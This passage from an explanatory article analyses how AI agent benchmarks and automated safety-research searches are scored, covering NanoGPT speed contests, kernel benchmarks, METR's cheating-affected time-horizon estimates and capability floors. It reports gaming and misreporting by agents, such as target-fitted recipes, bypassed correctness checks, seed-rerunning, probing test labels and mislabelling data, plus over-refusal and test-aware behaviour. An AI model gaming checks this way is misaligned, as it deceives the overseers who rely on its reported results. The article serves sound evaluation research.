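| Kimi K3, with Prime Intellect's own agent software | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between the baseline and the human claim. Its lead in the third column comes partly from its longer run, since after 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5. Prime Intellect reports, however, that these two models lead the others whether the budget is set in time, experiments or output.

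Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, which favors lucky runs. If two runs differ by 54 steps on average and results follow a bell curve, the best of three would be about 40 steps better than the model's average. The selection is similar for most models, so it affects the ranking less than it affects the step counts.

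GPT-5.5 is the only model in this table that also ran in May, when it reached 2,950 steps. In August it stopped at 3,234, with much less time and no access to human entries or another agent's notes. The figures do not show how much each of these differences mattered, but the May result seems to depend as much on the information and time available as on the model.

According to Prime Intellect, nearly all the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better models handled noise more carefully. They tested borderline recipes on three seeds and ran eight only when the odds justified it. After adding a component, they checked whether the older ones still helped. Weaker models dropped whole families of methods after a bad result on one seed, and Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of errors in its own code.

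### Recipes fitted to the target

A recipe can pass every rerun and still be of little use elsewhere. METR asked the maintainer of the NanoGPT contest to review the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made. The maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's.

One rejected change from Opus 4.8 continued training past the end of the schedule and stopped at the first check that met the target, saving about 0.55 percent. A rejected change from GPT-5.5 saved about 0.5 percent by stopping updates to some of the network's largest layers once the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28. METR treats such changes as a special case of reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. The maintainer thought freezing layers late in training was reasonable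 in itself, but these versions depended on one exact loss, and somebody training a different network would have no such number to build around.

No statistical test detects this, because the gain is real under the contest's rules. A person who knew the field had to judge which changes might be useful elsewhere. An easier first check would be to rerun the recipe with a target of 3.27 or 3.29. If the recipe loses its advantage when the target moves by 0.01, it is probably fitted to the original target.

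One response is to reward quality beyond the target. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) includes a NanoGPT prompt that values each 0.001 of loss below 3.28 at roughly 20 seconds of training time, down to a loss of 3.25. This is very generous compared with ClassicLarry's value of about half a second on H100 processors, and the slower A100s used here explain only part of the 40-fold difference. An agent maximizing only the combined score would therefore train longer to reach 3.25, which would become the new target. To prevent this, the prompt includes a rule that any trade between time and loss is a wasted attempt, but the rule works only if something enforces it, because the score itself rewards the trade.

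### Other constraints: correct kernels and small models

GPU kernels are the small programs that carry out a network's calculations on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark, asks language models to write faster kernels for 250 tasks. A kernel counts only if its outputs match those of a reference program on random inputs, within a small tolerance. For a required speed-up $p$, the score is

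$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{kernel } i \text{ is correct and more than } p \text{ times as fast}\right].$$

A fast but wrong kernel scores zero, just as a fast entry that misses the target gets no recorded time. Seeds matter much less for kernels, because a kernel usually gives nearly the same output each time. The weak point is the correctness check, because a program can be right on every input the benchmark tries and wrong on others, or it can interfere with the check itself.

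In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made some kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were false, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in some cases. Speed-ups that large should have prompted an independent test before publication, but an exploit that produced only a 3 percent speed-up would be much harder to notice.

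METR changed its NanoGPT set-up after seeing agents try to cheat in early versions. The agent can edit the training code but not the timer or the program that checks the loss. The checking program calculates the loss from the network's predictions, so the agent cannot just report a number. A separate test confirms that the network is untrained when the clock starts. These protections would not have stopped the recipes the maintainer rejected.

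OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest ranks entries by the loss they reach in ten minutes of training. An entry must fit within 16 megabytes, and its evaluation must finish within a further ten minutes. To set a record, an entrant must improve the loss by at least 0.005 nats, the unit in which the NanoGPT contest measures loss, and provide enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. Searching through seeds for a lucky start may lead to disqualification.

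The 0.005 minimum protects against selection much better than the significance test alone. If the noise is similar to NanoGPT's, two sets of eight runs of the same recipe would have means about 0.0007 apart, so a false improvement of 0.005 would be almost eight standard errors. Even a search through a million variants would be very unlikely to produce one. However, small real improvements do not count by themselves. The attention gates in the Yale students' NanoGPT record lowered the loss by 0.0045, which would have fallen just short. Entrants have to combine several such gains, which makes it harder to tell which changes in a record lowered the loss.

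The minimum does not protect against recipes that exploit the evaluation. Parameter Golf gives entrants a lot of freedom in how they evaluate their models. In *Return to the Competition*, a participant named Maio describes a method that adjusts 1,536 numbers for each 96-token window during evaluation, or 16 per token. With 64 adjustment steps per window, it beat the lookup tables of word sequences that the organisers had already banned. Maio thought that version too aggressive to submit and entered one with 48 steps, but admitted not knowing where optimisation during evaluation becomes memorisation of the test text. A size limit is much less of a constraint if a small model can memorise the answers during evaluation.

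### How to count a run that broke the rules

When an agent cheats, the organisers have to decide how to score its run, and that choice can affect the result more than any difference between models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World gives the three resulting estimates.

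| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts such runs as failures. Leaving them out removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

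The estimates are so far apart because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves eight honestly, fails seven and cheats on five. Its success rate is 40 percent if the five count as failures, 53 percent if they are left out, and 65 percent if they count as successes. The model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50 percent, is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. If the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule can change the horizon a lot.

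How runs that break the rules are counted also affects a speed contest. If an entry's ten-minute recipe reaches the target within the rules in six runs out of ten, misses it in two and breaks the rules in two, its expected time to the target with restarts is 16.7 minutes when the rule-breaking runs count as failures. Leaving those runs out gives 13.3 minutes, and counting them as successes gives 12.5.

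Leaving invalid runs out of the score rewards an agent for cheating when it is about to fail. In the example with 20 tasks, suppose the model would have failed all five tasks on which it cheated. Its success rate would have been 40 percent if it had behaved honestly, but cheating raises it to 53 percent even though every cheat was caught. Counting invalid runs as failures removes that incentive, but it underrates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Under either rule, undetected cheating still counts as success.

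## Scoring safety methods found by AI agents under a capability floor

AI agents have also searched for training methods that make other models safer, under rules much like those of a speed contest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

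### The objective and the capability check

Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent wrote a training method, used it to train the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor, and sent the resulting weights to a separate scoring program. The agents saw their scores but no test questions. They proposed 1,601 methods in all.

Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. If the original model scores $b_i$ on benchmark $i$ and the trained model scores $s_i$, where 1 is perfect, the method closes a fraction $c_i$ of the gap. Its total score $S$ is the geometric mean over the $k$ benchmarks:

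$$c_i = \frac{s_i - b_i}{1 - b_i}, \qquad S = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}.$$

A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 percent on another scores 20 percent, below the ordinary average of 42.5 percent. If any benchmark fails to improve, the total is zero. This matters because gains on one benchmark may not carry over to others. In a separate test, agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions. Their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but 2 percent and minus 12 percent on two related ones.

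Capability did not count towards the score, but losing too much of it disqualified a method. Every trained model answered 300 questions from MMLU (multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects), 200 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), and 200 prompts from IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a required format). A method failed if its 95 percent confidence interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the original model's.

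The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the safety gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The top method for each behaviour also beat the original model on a safety benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they treat a third test, Petri, as the cleanest. In Petri, one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and a judge rates the worst response from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every behaviour and conversation length, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

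Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers and trained each with three seeds. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven behaviours that the humans worked on. But the humans submitted their ideas without any feedback, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' scores upwards and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. For deception, Anthropic reports that one search closed 82 percent of the gap and that several searches closed 85 percent on average. The search seems repeatable, but these figures do not show how much one method's score would vary if it were retrained with new seeds.

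### Gains that did not carry over to Petri

For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from the bottom to the top of the leaderboard, leaving out any that failed the capability check. A lower rating means safer behaviour.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
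| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already achieved nearly all of the improvement on Petri. On deception, the winning method did no better on Petri than the middle one, although it had closed much more of the gap on the benchmarks. Four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to distinguish a real plateau from slow improvement, but the results suggest that part of the later progress was specific to the benchmarks.

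### What a method could lose and still pass

The capability check detects only large losses. On 200 questions, the interval for a score of 80 percent extends 5.5 points below it, and the interval for a score of 68 percent extends 6.5 points above it. The two intervals therefore separate only after a measured drop of about 12 points, and a method that truly lowered the score by 10 points would pass about two times in three. An ordinary test of the difference at the 5 percent level would be stricter, disqualifying a method after a measured drop of about 8 points.

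Several methods reduced capability a lot by these measures. The reported methods lowered IFEval scores for all ten behaviours compared with the original models, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method against reward hacking also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. But MMLU scores stayed flat or rose for eight of the ten behaviours.

Any one of these drops could be chance, but if each IFEval result were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only one time in 1,024. The ten searches were not independent, because they shared five original models and one set of prompts, but a real decline is still the most likely explanation. Chen and colleagues write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". In its summary, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". In the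 conclusion of the study's original version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote "preserving", which the later version changed to "largely preserving".

The IFEval scores may even understate the loss of capability. The winning deception method trained the model to obey format instructions that a program could check, an idea its write-up credits to IFEval. This was within the rules and may have taught a useful skill, but it may also have preserved the model's ability to follow the kind of instruction IFEval checks better than its ability to follow other kinds. In another search, an agent planned to model training data on IFEval's categories and describe the data as generic, which the study's monitor counted as cheating.

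### Refusing more to look safer

A model can look safe only because it refuses too many requests, and MMLU would not reveal this. Chen and colleagues added a direct check on refusals in a week-long experiment on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. They used a Petri audit of 548 conversations to rate each trained model on ten kinds of harm together and on over-refusal. The over-refusal scale ran from 1, for no unjustified refusals, to 10, for refusing a harmless request. A model failed if its whole confidence interval lay above the original model's interval.

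| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, original model | 1.011 | 1.002 |
| Limit (top of that model's interval) | 1.024 | 1.005 |
| Over-refusal, winner | 1.047 | 1.015 |
| Winner's interval | 1.024 to 1.071 | 1.004 to 1.030 |
| Winner's safety score | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Highest safety score that failed a check | 48.0 | 54.4 |

Both winners have average ratings above the limit and passed only because their intervals just reached down to it. They resemble the DAWNBench entries that passed the 94 percent accuracy target by only a few images. The rise for GLM-4-32B is roughly 2.6 standard errors, estimated from the intervals, so an ordinary test of the difference would have disqualified that winner. But the rise is tiny, equivalent to about two of the 548 conversations going from the best rating to the worst.

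The check still prevented a much worse outcome, in which the agents would have won by making the model less helpful. The GLM submission with a safety score of 48 had an over-refusal rating of 1.87, equivalent to about one conversation in ten going from the best rating to the worst. All the submissions that scored between it and the winner also failed on over-refusal.

Chen and colleagues used similar checks when Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 percent of the safety gap on Petri, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent after Anthropic's full safety training. Because the 65 percent is the best of many scores on one audit, the true difference is probably somewhat larger.

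### An earlier study with no floor

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set no floor on other abilities. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weak one, a stand-in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The single score was the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}},$$

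where $A$ is accuracy and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about \$18,000.

A floor was less necessary here because the score is an accuracy, so refusing to answer could not raise it. The trained model could still have become worse at other tasks. The score also did not account for the compute needed to use a method. One method that scored 0.93 combines 16 separately trained models and shows each one every pair of answers in both orders, so a single judgement takes 32 passes through a network, compared with one for an ordinary model.

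The agents could submit as often as they liked, and they used this in ways the researchers had not foreseen. Some tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one. Others worked out the correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On mathematics questions, an agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the weak model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that used these tricks.

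The methods had mixed results on new tasks. The best one, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, one method gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78, so the trial does not show how the 0.97 method would have done.

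### Fifty candidates and a floor of 79 percent

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of ordinary questions correctly, and the organisers allow a safety method to cost one point, which sets the floor at 79 percent. They test each candidate on 1,000 questions and accept it if it scores at least 79 percent. For a method whose true accuracy is 78 percent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{1000}} \approx 0.0131,$$

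so the floor is only 0.76 standard errors above its true accuracy. It passes about 22 percent of the time. If an agent submits 50 such methods, about 11 of them pass.

These false passes may also rank highest. If giving up some capability makes it easier to reduce harm, methods below the floor will tend to have better safety scores than methods that meet it. Suppose the agent also finds ten methods that don't reduce capability. About eight of those pass, so 11 of the 19 accepted methods are below the floor, and the top-ranked method is probably one of those 11.

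A stricter rule asks for proof that the true accuracy is at least 79 percent. If the organisers want at most a 1 percent chance of accepting a method exactly at the floor, and a 90 percent chance of accepting one that costs nothing, the number of questions they need is about

$$n = \frac{(2.326 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.80 \times 0.20}{0.01^2} \approx 21{,}000.$$

The two numbers in the bracket are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 1 percent and 10 percent. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that the original model's accuracy is known exactly. MMLU's full test set of 14,042 questions is too small.

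Giving both models the same questions reduces this number, just as it made the comparison of ImageNet networks on the Flickr photographs more precise. If exactly one of the two models is right on 5 percent of the questions, the organisers need about 6,500 questions, and if that share is 10 percent, they need about 13,000. Clearing a method that changes few of the model's answers therefore takes far fewer questions than clearing one that changes many but gains as many correct answers as it loses.

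### Who has to prove what

Chen and colleagues use a common type of check, in which a method passes unless the test shows a significant drop. Under this rule, a method that lowers the score is more likely to pass if the test is small. The next table gives the chance of passing for a method that leaves the score unchanged and for one that lowers it by two points. "No significant drop" means that the score is not significantly below 80 percent in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

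| Rule | Questions | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 79% | 1,000 | 79% | 22% |
| No significant drop | 100 | 95% | 87% |
| No significant drop | 1,000 | 95% | 52% |
| No significant drop | 21,000 | 95% | almost 0% |
| Proof of at least 79%, at the 1% level | 100 | under 2% | under 1% |
| Proof of at least 79%, at the 1% level | 1,000 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Proof of at least 79%, at the 1% level | 21,000 | 90% | almost 0% |

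If a method passes whenever the test shows no significant drop in capability, someone who wants a damaging method to pass has a reason to use as few questions as possible. Requiring proof that capability stayed above the floor removes this incentive, because a small test then hurts only the entrant, who has a reason to run a larger one.

Medical researchers use the second approach in non-inferiority trials. When an effective drug already exists, a new one may be worth having because it is cheaper or has fewer side effects, even if it works no better. Before the trial, researchers set a margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. They assume the new drug is worse by at least that margin and accept it only if the data rule this out. In practice, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie on the acceptable side of the margin. A capability floor one point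 below the original model's score sets a margin of one point.

The approach has a weakness that would carry over to safety research. A badly run trial makes two drugs look alike, for example because many patients stop taking either one, and the new drug passes if no difference shows. An insensitive capability test can likewise hide a loss of capability and let a safety method pass. Chen and colleagues avoided one such problem by letting the small models write out their working on GSM8K. Asking for only the final answer lowered accuracy so much that a real loss would not have shown.

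Small losses can also add up over successive approvals. If each new drug only has to come within a margin of the last one approved, effectiveness can decline a little each time, which medical statisticians call biocreep. Suppose a company applies ten safety methods in turn, each lowering accuracy by 0.9 points, and compares each model with its predecessor. All ten stay within the one-point margin, but accuracy falls from 80 to 71 percent. If the floor stays at 79 percent, the second method fails. Chen and colleagues compared every model with the original, so this could not happen within their searches, but it could happen if each released model became the reference for the next.

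### Which benchmark rules carry over

Safety methods should be scored over repeated training runs, as in time-to-target benchmarks, but the number of runs needed depends on the claim. A company that deploys one particular set of weights can test those weights at length, and its users are not affected if other seeds failed. A claim that a method works for other people on other models needs several seeds, as a speed record does. Agents may also be tempted to use repeats to cheat. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged for cheating, 26 involved rerunning the same thing in the hope of a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, and no other kind of cheating did.

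Counting the time lost to failed runs matters less for safety methods than in a speed contest. If a method meets the floor in four runs out of five, restarts raise its expected time by a quarter, or 15 minutes when training and testing take about half an hour each. A harmful model that passes is a more serious failure, and its harm can't be measured as a multiple of training time. As in a speed contest, a method that misses the floor should count as a failure, whatever its safety score. Chen and colleagues applied this rule to both agents and humans.

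Fresh test data matters more here, because agents can learn from every score they receive. Chen and colleagues kept a safety benchmark hidden under a separate user account, but they tested every method on the same 700 capability questions, and agents learned each time whether they had passed. Chen and colleagues could have checked the winning methods on more than 13,000 unused MMLU questions. A final test of the capability floor should use new questions, as should a final test of safety.

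Testing on other models and tasks should also count for more than it did in AlgoPerf, whose organisers dropped held-out workloads because they barely affected the ranking. But in the weak-to-strong study, the best method's score fell by half when it was tested on code. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, found that training settings chosen for one small model cut another model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 46 to 12 percent.

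Limiting tuning works poorly. Wen and colleagues report that capping submissions stopped the tricks only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents just used their submissions more carefully. Counting tuning time toward the score, as AlgoPerf's self-tuning contest does, makes sense when every user has to repeat the search, but a safety method needs to be found only once. Publishing the number of scored attempts would be more useful, because readers could judge how much luck went into the best one, as would giving humans and agents the same number of attempts when comparing them.

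MLPerf's reference convergence points are harder to copy, because there is no equivalent for safety scores of the correction factor that MLPerf can apply to a suspiciously fast time. A large jump in a safety score can still trigger an inspection, since an unusually good score was often a sign that the model had become less willing to help. On Qwen2.5-72B, all 12 submissions that failed a check but outscored the winner had failed on over-refusal. When agents optimised only for HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, the methods that refused too much closed 80 percent of the gap, compared with 29 percent for the rest.

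METR exposed false speed gains by rerunning the agents' recipes at least 40 times. Organisers should confirm safety methods in a similar way, by retraining the model from the submitted code with new seeds, and should then also test both harm and capability on new questions. In the example with 50 candidates, they could test the accepted methods this way from the highest safety score down and stop at the first that passes. If all 11 false passes rank at the top, that takes at least 12 large tests. The organisers would also have to decide in advance how to divide the 1 percent error rate among those tests.

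### Where the comparison fails

In a speed contest, time is measured directly, and only the constraint, reaching the target quality, is estimated from a sample. When agents search for safety methods under a capability floor, the objective is an estimate too, because a safety score uses a sample of artificial situations to predict how a model will behave in real ones. Optimisation then exploits errors in either the safety score or the capability measurement.

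Unlike an image classifier, the trained model can also recognise that it is being tested, and it might behave well only during audits. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues checked for this by rating signs in the conversation that the model recognised the test. This check would miss a model that recognised the test but didn't mention it.

Some of the most important harms are rare. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks average about 200 test examples. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in 200, and an agent cannot reduce a rate that it measures as zero. To show with 95 percent confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations, testers would need to sample about 30,000 conversations from the situations in which the model will work and find no cases.

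A capability floor protects only the abilities it covers. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, but did not test others such as writing, programming and conversation in other languages. They note that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not test. They also did not test whether the safety gains would persist after further training on other tasks.

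Much safety research has no agreed score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone falsely confident that a model is safe. Repeated runs and new questions reduce random error, but they don't correct a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, because every run and question shares the same fault.

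### Fixing safety and optimising something else

The two quantities can also change places. Organisers could fix the highest acceptable rate of harm, $h^{*}$, and let agents minimise the cost in capability, money or unnecessary refusals:

$$\min_{m} \; \text{cost}(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(m) \le h^{*}.$$

Zhang and colleagues gave their agent a task of this kind. The agent had to bring the rate of unsafe responses below 5 percent and lose no more than 1 percent on capability benchmarks, while refusing as few harmless requests as possible.

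Ramirez and colleagues' argument about non-negotiable requirements supports this design. If a company would not release a model above a certain rate of harm, that rate belongs in the constraint. Fixing the safety level also stops agents from chasing benchmark points that mean little. On deception, the methods in the upper half of Chen and colleagues' leaderboard brought no visible gain on Petri, so the effort might have been more useful for recovering the lost instruction following. Capability is also easier to measure than harm, because it has large sets of questions with known answers, so it is the safer of the two to optimise heavily.

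The drawback is that agents will use up whatever margin the constraint leaves. Models that pass a capability floor by luck are slightly less able than they seem, whereas those that pass a limit on harm by luck are slightly more dangerous than they seem. Organisers who set a limit on harm therefore have to demand proof that models meet it, and they need a much better safety test than they would need only to rank methods.

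Zhang and colleagues' results show how hard that is even at 5 percent. On sycophancy, their method produced unsafe responses to 5.3 percent of a set of harmful queries unlike those used in training. Their description implies that this set had roughly 110 queries. If so, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 percent to more than 11 percent, and the true rate could be above or below a 5 percent limit. The capability result is also too uncertain to show whether the method met its limit. The MMLU-Pro score fell by only half a point, from 52.9 to 52.4 percent, but each score has an uncertainty of 2.5 points, which is too large to confirm a loss of less than one point.

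For a limit of 5 percent, larger tests would easily solve this, since 59 queries without an unsafe response are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit. Fixing the safety level therefore looks like the better design for common, well-measured failures such as sycophancy. For rare harms, nobody can yet verify a strict limit with a practical amount of testing. A search that reduces harm while keeping capability above a floor at least does not require anyone to certify that the harm is low enough.
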